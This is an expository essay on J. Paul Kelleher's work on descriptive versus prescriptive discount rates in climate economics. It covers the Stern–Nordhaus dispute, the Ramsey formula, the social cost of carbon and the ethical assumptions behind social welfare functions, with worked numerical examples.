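# J. Paul Kelleher on descriptive versus prescriptive discounting in climate policy

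## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discount rates

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future money. J. Paul Kelleher, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who works on climate and health policy, argues that no single discount rate is correct for judging climate policy until the analyst says what task the rate is for. Two economists can use different rates without contradicting each other if they are answering different questions.

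The discount rate strongly affects climate policy because people alive now must pay to cut emissions, while most of the harm from warming will come much later. The best-known dispute over the rate began with the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned in 2005 and Nicholas Stern's team released in 2006. Stern discounted future damage at 1.4 percent a year and called for prompt, strong action. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize for his models of the climate and the economy, used a rate about four times as high and favoured a more gradual policy. Stern chose his rate largely on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus matched his to the returns that investors earn in markets.

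Kelleher first wrote about the subject in *Energy Policy and the Social Discount Rate* (2012), a short non-technical introduction to its ethics. *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017) examines whether economists may give well-being less weight merely because it comes later, and leaves the question partly open. *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2017), published in a Georgetown law journal, distinguishes five positions in the dispute. In 2018 he published two papers with the climate economist Gernot Wagner. *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* discusses what it means for economics to prescribe, and *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates* makes a technical correction to official American advice.

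The book chapter *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump* is about the price that the US government has put on emissions, and *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (2019) is about Nordhaus's method. By the draft chapter *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024), Kelleher had come to think that philosophers had misdirected some of their criticism of Nordhaus. His book *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) develops the point about tasks further by distinguishing four concepts that the phrase "social cost of carbon" covers.

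### Scoring whole futures

Climate economists compare possible futures by describing each as a consumption path, which lists the world's population and average consumption per person for every year, with all goods and services expressed as one dollar figure. They usually model everyone alive in a given year as consuming the same amount. Kelleher calls this assumption obviously false but adopts it to keep the exposition simple.

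A social welfare function gives each feasible path a score, and the scores put the paths in order from best to worst. The commonest function in climate economics is the discounted utilitarian one:

W = the sum, over all years t, of N_t × w(c_t) × 1/(1 + δ)^t

Here N_t is the number of people alive in year t, c_t is what each of them consumes, and w turns consumption into well-being. The last factor reduces the weight given to well-being in later years, by an amount that depends on δ, the pure time discount rate. If δ is zero, a unit of well-being counts the same no matter when someone enjoys it. If δ is 1.5 percent, a unit enjoyed a century from now counts for about 23 percent of a unit enjoyed today.

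The function w usually has the form c^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or the natural logarithm of c when η is 1. η determines how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar does half as much good for the richer person when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

A hypothetical example shows how δ can change the ranking of a policy. Suppose two generations of equal size live thirty years apart, and each person consumes $100. A policy would take $10 from each person in the earlier generation and give $15 to each person in the later one. With η at 1, the earlier people lose 0.105 units of well-being each and the later people gain 0.140. The function ranks the policy above doing nothing at a δ of 0.1 percent a year, but below it at 1.5 percent. The ranking reverses at a δ of about 0.95 percent.

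### The Ramsey formula and the Ramsey rule

Policy analysts mostly work with dollars, so they need a rate for discounting dollars. This is the consumption discount rate, ρ, and it is what economists usually mean by "the social discount rate". Kelleher explains it as a hurdle. If ρ is 6 percent, giving up a dollar of consumption this year must add more than $1.06 to somebody's consumption next year to move the world to a path with a higher score.

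The function W already contains this rate. Under W, an extra dollar in year t adds c_t^(−η)/(1 + δ)^t to the score. Between one year and the next, consumption per person grows at the rate g, so the worth of an extra dollar falls by a factor of (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η. For small percentages that comes very close to

ρ = δ + η × g

which Kelleher calls the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and economist whose 1928 paper on saving founded this branch of economics. A future dollar is worth less for two separate reasons: the function may give later well-being less weight (δ), and later people may be richer and so get less out of a dollar (η × g). The growth in question is growth in consumption after climate damage, as Kelleher and Wagner insist, and it need not be positive. If warming made people poorer by 1 percent a year, with δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, then ρ would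 be −0.9 percent and a dollar next year would count for more than a dollar now.

Economists often give Ramsey's name to a second equation that looks almost the same:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the return on investment, or what the economy yields next year on an extra dollar invested this year. Kelleher calls the equation with r the Ramsey rule and wants it kept separate from the formula for ρ. The formula follows from W alone, so choosing W, δ and η fixes ρ for every year of every path, regardless of how profitable investment is. The Ramsey rule also depends on the return on investment, and it holds only on the path that W ranks highest. Suppose ρ is 3 percent and investments return 5 percent. Moving a dollar from consumption to investment then raises the path's score, and moving more dollars keeps raising it until the return equals the discount rate. The two must therefore be equal on the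 top-ranked path.

Stern's function gives a ρ of 1.4 percent. If ordinary investments return 5 or 6 percent, the formula still holds, but the rule does not hold in the actual economy, because people are saving too little by the standard of his function.

Using the rule as a guide to policy also takes a further premise, that W captures everything that matters to the choice. Kelleher's example of people who would deny this is a trio of environmental economists, David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya. They would first decide what future generations have a right to, and only then look for the highest-scoring path that respects those rights. The formula still gives their discount rate. But they have no reason to push investment up or down until r equals ρ if doing so would breach somebody's rights. Kelleher was not always so careful himself: in the Georgetown paper he derived a single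 "Ramsey equation" from the function and then described it as a condition on the best path. (That paper and the 2018 paper on prescriptivism also swap the two Greek letters, writing δ for the consumption rate and ρ for the pure time rate.)

### What the two rates do to a future loss

Stern set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3 percent a year. Nordhaus, in his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, used a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2. With growth of about 2 percent, the formula gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent, which Kelleher rounds to "roughly 6%".

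| | δ | η | g | ρ | $1,000 of damage in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | about $5 |
| Nordhaus, rounded up | | | | 6% | about $3 |

Kelleher writes that Nordhaus gives a loss a century away one-hundredth of the weight that Stern does. With yearly compounding, Stern's weight is about 84 times Nordhaus's if Nordhaus's discount rate is 6 percent, and about 53 times if it is 5.5 percent, so even rounding the rate matters over a century.

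Stern discounted future well-being by 0.1 percent a year. As Kelleher points out, this rate accounts for the risk that humanity will die out for reasons unrelated to the policy, leaving nobody to enjoy the benefits. It implies a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction over a century. Apart from that risk, Stern gave the well-being of every generation equal weight.

Kelleher and Wagner observe that debates between the two camps have more often been about δ than about η. Yet δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's, and the rest comes from η and the growth forecast. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1 percent, and the $1,000 loss would count as about $18. If Stern had used Nordhaus's δ, his rate would have been 2.8 percent, and the loss would count as about $63.

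Stern and Nordhaus also arrived at their parameters in different ways. Stern chose his and calculated the discount rate from them. Nordhaus assumed that the Ramsey rule holds in the real world, put in an observed return and an observed growth rate, and looked for values of δ and η that fit. Many pairs fit. With a return of 5.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, for example, a δ of 3.5 percent and an η of 1 would fit as well as the pair he used. His δ is therefore not a judgment about what the present owes the future, and he did not present it as one.

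### The social cost of carbon

The discount rate affects policy most directly through the social cost of carbon (SCC), the value in today's money of the harm done over time by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Kelleher defines the SCC as the drop in W from emitting one more ton now, divided by the drop in W from consuming one dollar less now, with both drops measured from the path the world would follow without new climate policy. If the extra ton lowers W forty times as much as the lost dollar does, the SCC is $40. When the changes are small enough, discounting each year's damage at ρ and adding up the results gives the same answer. A hypothetical ton that did $1 of damage every year for a century would have an SCC of about $54 at 1.4 percent and about $17 at 6 percent. The SCC depends on W, and a different function built for a different purpose has its own SCC, so Kelleher thinks it can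 be a serious mistake to speak of "the" SCC at all.

### "Descriptive" and "prescriptive"

The names for the two camps predate the Stern Review. Kelleher and Wagner trace them to a chapter by Kenneth Arrow and five other economists in the 1995 assessment by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The prescriptive approach uses ethical argument to set the value parameters in the Ramsey formula, while the descriptive approach takes the rate from market behavior. A later IPCC report on limiting climate change, by Working Group III, associated the prescriptive approach with relatively low rates and the descriptive approach with rates of at least 6 percent.

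Kelleher finds the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" "quite imperfect", because both camps tell governments what to do. Stern concluded that strong action was "clearly warranted". Nordhaus said he was modelling what markets and governments do, but he called the emissions path his model produced "optimal". Kelleher keeps the labels as shorthand for where someone gets the parameters. Even then they do not sort people neatly, since Stern defended his δ on ethical grounds but drew on studies of consumer behaviour for his η.

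The bigger trouble is that each label covers people who want different things from a discount rate. In the Georgetown paper Kelleher separates five approaches:

- Opportunity-cost descriptivism: discount at the market return, to check whether the same money would produce more if invested elsewhere.
- Goulder-Williams descriptivism, after the economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams: discount at the market return, to find policies whose winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain.
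- Revealed-ranking descriptivism: use market rates to rank paths by the preferences of people now alive.
- All-things-considered prescriptivism: choose the parameters by ethical argument, to rank paths by everything that matters morally.
- Value-only prescriptivism: choose the parameters by ethical argument, to rank paths by how much good they contain, leaving justice and rights to be weighed separately.

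Kelleher rejects opportunity-cost descriptivism because market returns leave out the harm that investments do to third parties. He also rejects Goulder-Williams descriptivism because he thinks the compensation test behind it is unsound. He regards the remaining three views as largely compatible, because one person could want all three rankings and use a different discount rate for each. But he says economists who use revealed-ranking descriptivism should present the result as a report on the present generation's preferences, not as an answer to the moral question of what that generation owes to later ones.

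## Nordhaus's market-based discount rate

Nordhaus has defended market rates in more than one way, and Kelleher has changed his mind about which defence deserves most attention. In his 2017 Georgetown paper, Kelleher thought Nordhaus might be testing whether future people could compensate the present generation for cutting emissions. By 2024 he thought Nordhaus might instead be working out what an efficient market in emissions would do if one existed. Nordhaus himself often argues more simply that money spent on the climate could earn more elsewhere.

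In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus ran DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, at his discount rate and at Stern's. His rate at the time was 4.3 percent, based on a δ of 3 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent. Goulder and Williams (2012) report the results in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*. At 4.3 percent, the model's recommended emissions cut for 2015 was 14 percent, with a carbon price of $35 a ton. At Stern's 1.4 percent, the recommended cut was 53 percent, with a price of $360.

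### Opportunity cost

In *The Climate Casino* (2013), Nordhaus wrote that building wind farms that yield 1 percent a year would be a bad choice for a country that borrows at 5 or 10 percent. He concluded that "the discount rate should be primarily determined by the opportunity cost of capital", meaning what the same money would earn in other investments.

Kelleher illustrates the argument with a government project that costs $100 now and prevents $1,000 of climate damage in 100 years. If the $100 were invested at a market return of 6 percent, it would grow to about $33,900 over the century (Kelleher rounds this to $40,000). By this argument, the government should invest the money and give the proceeds to the people who would suffer the damage. Discounting at 6 percent leads to the same conclusion, because the $1,000 benefit is worth only about $3 today, less than the project's $100 cost.

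Kelleher rejects the test using an argument from John Broome, a moral philosopher and former economist. The 6 percent measures what investors receive and leaves out the harm their investments do to other people. Most private investment adds to greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose the $100 goes into a cement works that pays its owners 6 percent and whose emissions help to flood farmland decades later. The test includes the owners' return but omits the flood damage, which is the kind of harm climate economics exists to value.

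An analyst cannot simply subtract the harm from the return, either, because the harm occurs over many decades and adding it up requires a discount rate, which is what the analyst was trying to get from the market. Kelleher calls this a decisive reason not to use private returns as the social discount rate, and he thinks most economists would accept it.

Kelleher thinks analysts should still account for opportunity costs. If a climate project displaces another investment, they should work out what people would have consumed thanks to that investment, subtract the harm it would have done, and count the result as a cost of the project. They also need a consumption discount rate to compare consumption in different years, but they must justify it some other way.

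At Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, the $100 project passes if the government raises the money by reducing consumption today, because the cost is $100 and the benefit is worth about $249. If the money instead comes out of an investment whose owners would have reinvested everything at 6 percent and spent it in year 100, the project costs $33,900 of consumption in that year and saves only $1,000. It then fails unless the investment would also have done more than $32,900 of harm. A government that uses a low discount rate can therefore still recognize better uses of its money.

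The procedure is old. In his book review *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, Kelleher noted that Arrow and his co-authors had told ethical discounters in the 1990s to allow for opportunity costs, and that the economist William Cline had done so in 1992. Posner and Weisbach, both legal scholars, prefer to decide on ethical grounds how much each generation should receive, and then use market rates to find the cheapest way of providing it.

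Part of Nordhaus's point about wind farms still holds. Goulder and Williams consider a climate policy that increases the value of a social welfare function but returns less than ordinary capital. If the government must choose between that policy and doing nothing, it should adopt the policy. But if it could instead invest the same money in capital for later generations, that would help them more. Broome's objection still applies to the second comparison, because the return on capital must be measured after subtracting harm to third parties.

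### The compensation test

A policy is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers it to the status quo and nobody prefers the status quo. Few policies meet that standard, so cost-benefit analysts usually ask whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, and a policy that passes it is a potential Pareto improvement.

Goulder and Williams argue that market rates suit this test because compensation across generations depends on how the economy can actually move consumption between years. The return on capital shows this, unlike the rate from the Ramsey formula.

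Suppose that cutting a ton of emissions costs people today $5 and benefits people living in 100 years. The people who pay could borrow $5 to make up their loss and leave the debt to the beneficiaries. At 5 percent interest, the debt grows to about $658, so the cut passes only if the beneficiaries would pay at least that much for it. If they would pay only $100, it fails. Yet at Stern's 1.4 percent, a $100 benefit in 100 years is worth about $25 today, five times the cost. The two results are consistent because the first concerns whether the beneficiaries could repay the loan, and the second concerns whether the cut does more good than harm.

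Kelleher argues that the method doesn't depend on assuming that future people must pay for a decent climate, which may seem unfair. The analyst can instead assume that they have a right to one, then ask how much present people would pay to go on emitting, and whether that sum, left in the bank, would grow into what future people would accept for the damage. In both cases, the analyst uses the interest rate to compare present and future sums.

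Goulder and Williams gave little textual evidence that Nordhaus had this test in mind. Kelleher tried to supply more, relying mainly on what Nordhaus called a "fiscal policy experiment". Nordhaus imagined that the present generation makes the emissions cuts his model recommends and borrows enough to keep its own consumption unchanged. Later generations repay the debt, and everyone living more than fifty years from now can still consume more than they could have without the cuts. Nordhaus wrote that these cuts "by construction must be Pareto-improving" and said the same was not true of Stern's.

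The phrase "by construction" refers to the model's stopping point for emissions cuts, where the cost of avoiding the last ton equals the discounted benefit of avoiding it. If the discount rate is the market rate, avoiding each earlier ton brings later people more than enough to repay a loan for its cost.

Kelleher also thinks this reading explains a mistake in an IPCC diagram. The diagram plots future consumption against the present generation's consumption. A curve called the frontier marks the most the economy can provide. Business as usual lies below the curve because uncontrolled emissions leave both present and future people worse off than they could be. The IPCC placed Stern's and Nordhaus's preferred points on the frontier, up and to the left of business as usual, where present people consume less and future people consume more.

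Kelleher accepts this for Stern but not for Nordhaus. He cites a 2016 analysis by David von Below, Francis Dennig and Niko Jaakkola of the consumption path that Nordhaus's function ranks highest. On that path, early generations consume more than under business as usual and later ones less, at least into the twenty-third century. Nordhaus's top-ranked point therefore lies down and to the right. On Stern's path, early generations consume less and later ones more, from about 2040.

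According to Kelleher, the confusion arose because Nordhaus used "the optimum" for both the best consumption path and the accompanying emissions path. A government could follow only the emissions path by imposing a carbon tax without compensating anyone. The present generation would then lose a little and later generations would gain, which is the outcome at which the IPCC plotted Nordhaus. Kelleher notes in his chapter on the social cost of carbon that von Below and his colleagues call this policy the "naïve implementation".

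In 2012, commenting on lectures that Broome gave at the University of Michigan, Nordhaus likewise said that both his policies and Stern's lay to the northwest of the region where everyone gains. He added that if he could "rewind the clock twenty years" he would have separated climate policy from distributional policy, using the first to move the economy to the frontier and the second to choose a point on it. That remark supports the view that he cared more about efficiency than about ranking generations' gains and losses. It does not show that he relied on the compensation test, and Kelleher wrote in 2017 that his own argument did not depend on whether Nordhaus did. American officials had relied on it, since they cited the Kaldor-Hicks test by name.

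Kelleher thinks the test is unsound whoever uses it. It requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, so a policy can pass by enriching a rich person at a poor person's expense. The economist Robin Boadway proved in 1974 that the amount winners would pay can exceed the amount losers would accept even when no set of payments could leave everyone at least as well off. This can happen because analysts measure the amounts at one set of prices, and paying the compensation would change those prices. Finally, a change from X to Y and the change back can both pass the test, which leaves a government with no advice.

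The test's critics attack a stronger claim than Goulder and Williams make. Goulder and Williams write that passing the test makes a policy more appealing, other things being equal, and they acknowledge that the test ignores distribution. Their example avoids Boadway's problem because it involves one good and a transfer at a fixed return. But the problem is harder to dismiss for climate policy as a whole. Compensating a whole generation for rebuilding its energy system would take very large loans, which could well change interest rates.

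### An efficient market in emissions

In his 2019 essay on the Nobel prize, Kelleher instead read Nordhaus as predicting what countries would do if they could cooperate. Nordhaus and Zili Yang had written in 1996 that three things discourage a country from acting alone: the benefits are conjectural, they lie far in the future, and no single country can do much about warming. On this reading, the function in DICE describes the priorities that societies already show in their policies. This is close to Martin Weitzman's view that discount rates should follow the preferences people reveal, except that Nordhaus uses those preferences to make a forecast.

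The 2024 chapter places Nordhaus in general equilibrium theory, which studies how prices and trade bring all the markets in an economy into balance. The theory's only standard for evaluating outcomes is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would satisfy one person more without satisfying someone else less. Many outcomes meet this standard, including very unequal ones, and applying it doesn't involve weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

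Emissions make an economy inefficient because a market is missing. People in the next century might give up some wealth for a cooler climate, and people today might accept payment to emit less, but the two groups cannot trade. If they could, they would keep trading until avoiding one more ton of emissions cost as much as future people would pay to avoid it. A tax on emissions can stand in for that payment. When calculating the tax, economists usually assume that people today have the right to pollute, so the tax equals what everyone harmed by a ton would pay to prevent it.

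Those people live in different years, and Kelleher explains why interest rates are the right tool for combining their payments into one sum. A present emitter can turn a dollar into a larger sum next year by saving it, so she would want that larger sum in exchange for waiting. Discounting at the interest rate converts every future payment into the amount she would accept today instead. This conversion involves no judgment about how much future people matter. However, the theory requires the interest rates that would prevail in the efficient economy, which may differ from today's.

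The function W from the Stern debate reappears here with a different purpose. Under certain assumptions, every Pareto efficient outcome maximises some function of the same mathematical form. The main assumption is that people care about their descendants, but that this concern falls at a constant yearly rate for later generations. That rate, which Kelleher writes as θ, replaces δ, and a number describing consumers' preferences, written as σ, replaces η. Changing these numbers picks out a different efficient outcome. Stern's function ranks possible futures from best to worst, whereas this one identifies just one efficient future among many.

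Nordhaus finds the numbers as follows, keeping the familiar letters:

1. He assumes that today's economy maximises a function of this form, subject to the restriction that nobody cuts emissions. The restriction represents the missing market.
2. The Ramsey rule then holds for today's economy, so he can fill in observed figures. With a return of 5.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, the rule becomes 5.5 = δ + 2η, with δ in percent.
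3. Since many pairs fit, he chooses one of the two unknowns on other grounds and solves for the other.
4. He keeps the function, removes the restriction and maximises again. The result is meant to be the efficient path.
5. He adds up the harm from an extra ton along that path, discounting at the path's own interest rates, and recommends the total as a carbon tax.

The choice at the third step matters more than the perfect fit suggests. Pairs that agree about today's economy disagree as soon as growth changes. Here are the results if growth fell to 1 percent a year and stayed there for a century:

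| η | δ | Rate with 2% growth | Rate with 1% growth | $1,000 in 100 years, valued today, with 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | about $32 |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | about $20 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | about $12 |

An analyst cannot tell from one year's market data which row is right, so a descriptive method still requires a choice that affects the far future.

### Where the criticism should go

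Philosophers have usually objected that Nordhaus's positive δ treats later people's well-being as less important. Kelleher argues that this objection does not apply if Nordhaus is doing general equilibrium theory. In that case, δ would help identify an efficient outcome, and Nordhaus could use it while believing that all generations matter equally.

Several of Nordhaus's statements fit this reading. In 2008 he wrote that he chose his parameters to make accurate projections "rather than to be normative in nature". In 2013 he described his model as "an algorithm for finding the outcome of efficient competitive markets" and said that without stronger ethical assumptions its optimum "has no compelling normative properties".

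Other statements count against this interpretation. The same 2013 work can also be read as saying that the model compares policies by their effect on economic welfare. Nordhaus also continued to call his results "optimal" and "economically desirable". In 2019 Kelleher complained that nothing in the method justified those words. He noted that *The Climate Casino* gave the optimal warming as 2.8 degrees Celsius, while a slide in Nordhaus's prize lecture gave 4 degrees.

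Goulder and Williams attribute some of this ambiguity to DICE, in which one function both predicts how people behave and measures how well society is doing. They would keep Nordhaus's function for prediction and add a separate one to judge the results. Modelers could then set the second function's parameters on ethical grounds without making the forecasts less realistic.

Even on the general equilibrium reading, Kelleher finds important steps undefended. Nordhaus aims for the outcome that a market in emissions would produce if present people had the right to pollute and wealth stayed distributed between generations as it is now. If future people held the rights instead, trade could lead to a different outcome with a different tax, and because that outcome would also be efficient, we can't choose between the two on grounds of efficiency. Kelleher says Nordhaus never really defends his choice,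 and that several philosophical theories of what generations owe each other conflict with it.

Nordhaus also recommends only the carbon tax, although a government would need both the tax and a transfer of wealth between generations to reach his chosen outcome. In the imagined market, future people would pay present people to emit less, and both would gain. With only the tax, present people would lose because they would cut their emissions without compensation. The tax alone would therefore not produce the outcome that Nordhaus used to calculate it.

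The theorem about maximising a function applies to efficient outcomes, but today's economy is inefficient. For his calibration, Nordhaus therefore also assumes that today's economy maximises a function with the same form and parameters as the one his efficient target maximises. Kelleher reports this assumption without endorsing it. If it is false, Nordhaus cannot infer the target's parameters from the observed market return of 5.5 percent.

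The new reading changes Kelleher's assessment of Nordhaus's approach as well as his label for it. In 2017 Kelleher suspected Nordhaus of relying on a test that economists should have abandoned years ago. The general equilibrium approach is easy to confuse with that test because both discount future people's payments at interest rates, but it does not require the test. It requires only the claim that a gap between what future people would pay and what present people would accept shows that some improvement is possible. Boadway's proof concerns the stronger claim that a particular policy with such a gap makes an improvement possible. The fiscal policy experiment fits either reading, since its loan lets future people pay present people to emit less.

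For judging which future is best, Kelleher prefers a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi rather than general equilibrium theory. The theorem derives a broadly utilitarian ranking from a set of axioms. In a short piece about his book that Marshal Zeringue published as *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"* (2025), Kelleher called the theorem the proper foundation for evaluative climate economics and wrote that most climate economists do not use it.

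## The Stern Review and the case for ethical discounting

Stern set δ by moral argument, apart from the 0.1 percent for extinction risk. He wrote that a future generation has "the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one". He took η from studies of consumer behavior, although Kelleher notes that other passages in the Stern Review suggest this is a flawed way to choose it.

Stern's valuation of future damage depended heavily on his choice of η. If he had used an η of 2 and changed nothing else, his discount rate would have been 2.7 percent instead of 1.4 percent, and he would have valued $1,000 of damage a century from now at about $70 today instead of $249.

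Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who thinks ethics should guide both parameters, called the mixture "neither good economics nor good philosophy", as Kelleher and Wagner report. If consumer behaviour is the wrong evidence for δ, Stern needed to explain why it is the right evidence for η. That is hard to do, because η represents several things in the standard function: how strongly people avoid risk, how much a person dislikes swings in consumption over a lifetime, and how much a dollar for a poor generation counts relative to a dollar for a rich one. Studies of insurance and saving can provide evidence about the first two, but a government comparing generations needs to know the third.

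Stern's mixture can still be defended, because δ is purely a weight on well-being, whereas η partly reflects a fact about how much good an extra dollar does for people at different incomes. Moral theory can't supply that fact. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, points out that utilitarianism requires maximising well-being but doesn't specify how much well-being extra consumption brings. He also objects that Stern's δ of 0.1 percent allows only for extinction. Other events could also stop a policy from having its intended effect, so an allowance for all of them would be higher.

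### Whose values?

Stern's best-known critics objected to the moral half of his method. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, accused him of relying on "a priori philosopher-king ethical judgements". Economists, Weitzman wrote, should know the difference between their own preference for apples over oranges and other people's. Stern should at least have tried to infer society's δ from how people behave. (Kelleher and Wagner note that Weitzman himself defended a δ of zero in 2012.)

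Nordhaus accused Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", meaning rule by officials who apply a moral theory that their subjects may not share. He added that Stern was "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", and questioned why the whole world should use the parameters that one British team found persuasive.

Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out the democratic argument for market rates in two steps. First, interest rates reflect how willing people are to give up consumption now for consumption later, because savers who would accept less than the going rate would lend more and push the rate down. Second, a democratic government should discount future consumption at the rate its public reveals through saving and borrowing.

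Kelleher objects to the second step with David Hume's rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Data on saving show the trade-offs people make, but climate policy requires a judgment about the trade-offs a society should make. A descriptivist can supply the missing "ought" by arguing that democratic governments should follow their citizens' preferences. Kelleher and Wagner accept a similar claim about real democratic decisions, that if the public fairly chooses a policy, the government plausibly ought to carry it out. Descriptivists must therefore state and defend a moral premise, but Hume's rule doesn't show that the premise is false.

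Kelleher's other objection is stronger: even if public preferences should settle the matter, private saving and borrowing are arguably the wrong evidence of them. A woman who borrows at 15 percent to repair her car reveals something about her own needs this year, but very little about what she thinks her country owes to people living in 2150. Stern made the same point when he wrote that private lending doesn't necessarily answer the question "how do we, acting together, evaluate our responsibilities to future generations".

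A descriptivist could reply that people also save for their grandchildren, and Mintz-Woo stresses that economists' "preferences" can include moral and unselfish ones. But an interest rate combines all these motives in one number, and nobody can isolate the moral ones from it. For better evidence, Kelleher suggests focus groups and cites Shane Frederick's 2003 study of how people value future lives as an example of what researchers could do. He knew of no such work on the scale that policy would require.

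In 2009, David Anthoff, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe instead inferred δ and η from the behaviour of elected governments. They assumed that governments invest until the return equals their own discount rate, then worked backwards through the Ramsey rule, as Nordhaus does. Their method uses public rather than private choices, but the evidence still comes from interest rates, not from citizens' decisions about the distant future. Kelleher argues in his 2024 chapter that the method could at best recover the values nations actually hold, and philosophers could still ask which values should guide them.

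Broome answers Weitzman by taking the comparison with democracy seriously. A citizen can vote, and she can also put arguments into "the marketplace of ideas" to try to change how others vote. An economist who records preferences is doing something like counting votes, while one who argues for a low δ is taking part in the debate, as Stern did when he wrote a report that ministers could accept or reject. Broome's reply is a weaker defense of an official who puts a philosopher's δ into a formula that every agency must use, because the public may never hear the argument for it.

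Revealed-ranking descriptivism can still be legitimate if economists label the result as the present generation's preferences. A government might want to know which climate policies its citizens would willingly pay for. In the Georgetown paper, Kelleher writes that he has "tremendous sympathy" with critics who want more than that from a ranking. In a later chapter, he drafts a warning that economists should print with their results. It would describe the ranking as closer to "quantitative sociology or anthropology" than to applied ethics.

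### The moral assumptions behind the formula

Weitzman's complaint assumes that an economist can use the Ramsey formula without relying on moral reasoning. Kelleher and Wagner deny this in their 2018 paper, where they separate three claims:

- Axiom prescriptivism: analysts should use a priori reasoning, not observation, to choose the axioms, or basic conditions, that give a social welfare function its form.
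- Parameter prescriptivism: analysts should use a priori moral reasoning to set δ and η.
- Policy prescriptivism: governments should treat the resulting ranking as a recommendation.

Most of the dispute between Stern and his critics is about parameters. But economists have to settle the form of the social welfare function first, because the Ramsey formula follows only if that function adds up well-being across years. Ramsey assumed that it should. Later economists derived this additive form from axioms, but the economist Geoffrey Heal has shown that ordinary preferences easily violate the two leading sets of axioms.

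One set of axioms comes from Tjalling Koopmans and rules out nearly all cases in which the value of consumption in one year depends on consumption in another. Yet a person may enjoy a feast more after a lean year than after a year of feasts. The other set comes from Harsanyi and requires both individuals and society to obey expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but many people don't choose that way.

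An economist who keeps the additive form therefore can't claim to have found it in consumer behaviour. She must think a good ranking ought to satisfy the axioms even though people often break them. Kelleher and Wagner then ask why she may reason this way about the axioms but not about δ and η, which help define what it means for one future to be better than another.

She could answer that she has moral reasons for taking the numbers from the public, much as a constitution sets the rules of an election and leaves the result to the voters. Kelleher and Wagner accept this kind of analysis as legitimate, along with analysis that uses moral reasoning throughout. Their argument therefore allows Weitzman to infer δ from behaviour, but it undermines his suggestion that Stern stopped doing economics when he argued about δ on moral grounds.

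An economist can also deny that the function ranks futures as better or worse. On the general equilibrium reading of Nordhaus, it is only a mathematical device for picking out one efficient outcome. Its additive form then rests on assumptions about consumers, which an economist can defend as useful simplifications without appealing to moral axioms. The 2018 argument therefore doesn't apply to everyone who uses the Ramsey equation.

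An economist who takes this escape, however, can call an outcome efficient but can't call it better than other efficient outcomes. Heal's finding also becomes an empirical objection, since a model of consumers who obey the axioms may describe real consumers badly. Mintz-Woo adds that nobody's preferences are likely to fit a constant η, which modellers use because it keeps the calculations manageable. Modellers still need expert judgment to turn messy evidence into one number. The device also doesn't help an economist who wants to rank futures by society's own values, as Weitzman apparently did.

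### From a ranking to a recommendation

Kelleher and Wagner argue that both Stern and Nordhaus slipped into policy prescriptivism. They explain the term by comparison with a doctor writing a prescription, who tells the patient what to take rather than merely giving her something to think about.

A ranking of outcomes can leave out things that matter to a decision. In an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. She kills a visitor and uses the organs to save all five. If we look only at how many people live, this outcome is better than letting the five die, but most people think she acted wrongly. Someone can therefore rank outcomes by total well-being without accepting the utilitarian view that this ranking settles what to do.

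Stern acknowledged that his function had "no room" for ethical questions about how outcomes come about, and that rights, justice and freedom might point to different policies. He still concluded from its results, which supported a tax of $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, that strong action was clearly warranted. In *A Question of Balance*, Nordhaus criticised Stern for neglecting other ethical views that would lead to "vastly different prescriptions". Nordhaus didn't explore those views either, yet the policy he called "optimal" would allow 3.4 degrees Celsius of warming between 1900 and 2200.

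Stern's general conclusion is easier to defend than Nordhaus's. Many of the considerations Stern left out, such as the rights of people whose homes will flood, strengthen the case for cutting emissions. In 2015 Stern wrote that ethical arguments of this kind mattered at least as much as the modelling, and Kelleher says he does not mean to reject the Review's policy conclusions. The exact tax of $85 is harder to defend, because considerations outside the function could raise or lower it. Nordhaus took his parameters from observed behaviour, so if he meant his optimum as advice, he needed to explain why that behaviour should guide policy as well as why he could ignore rights and justice.

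### Goodness alone, or everything that matters

Prescriptivists also disagree about what a ranking should include. The IPCC illustrates the difference between goodness and justice with a rich country that gives money to a poor one. If the money compensates for damage from the rich country's emissions, the poor country has a right to it and the payment is a matter of justice. If the money does more good in the poor country, the rich country has a reason to give it even if nobody has a right to it.

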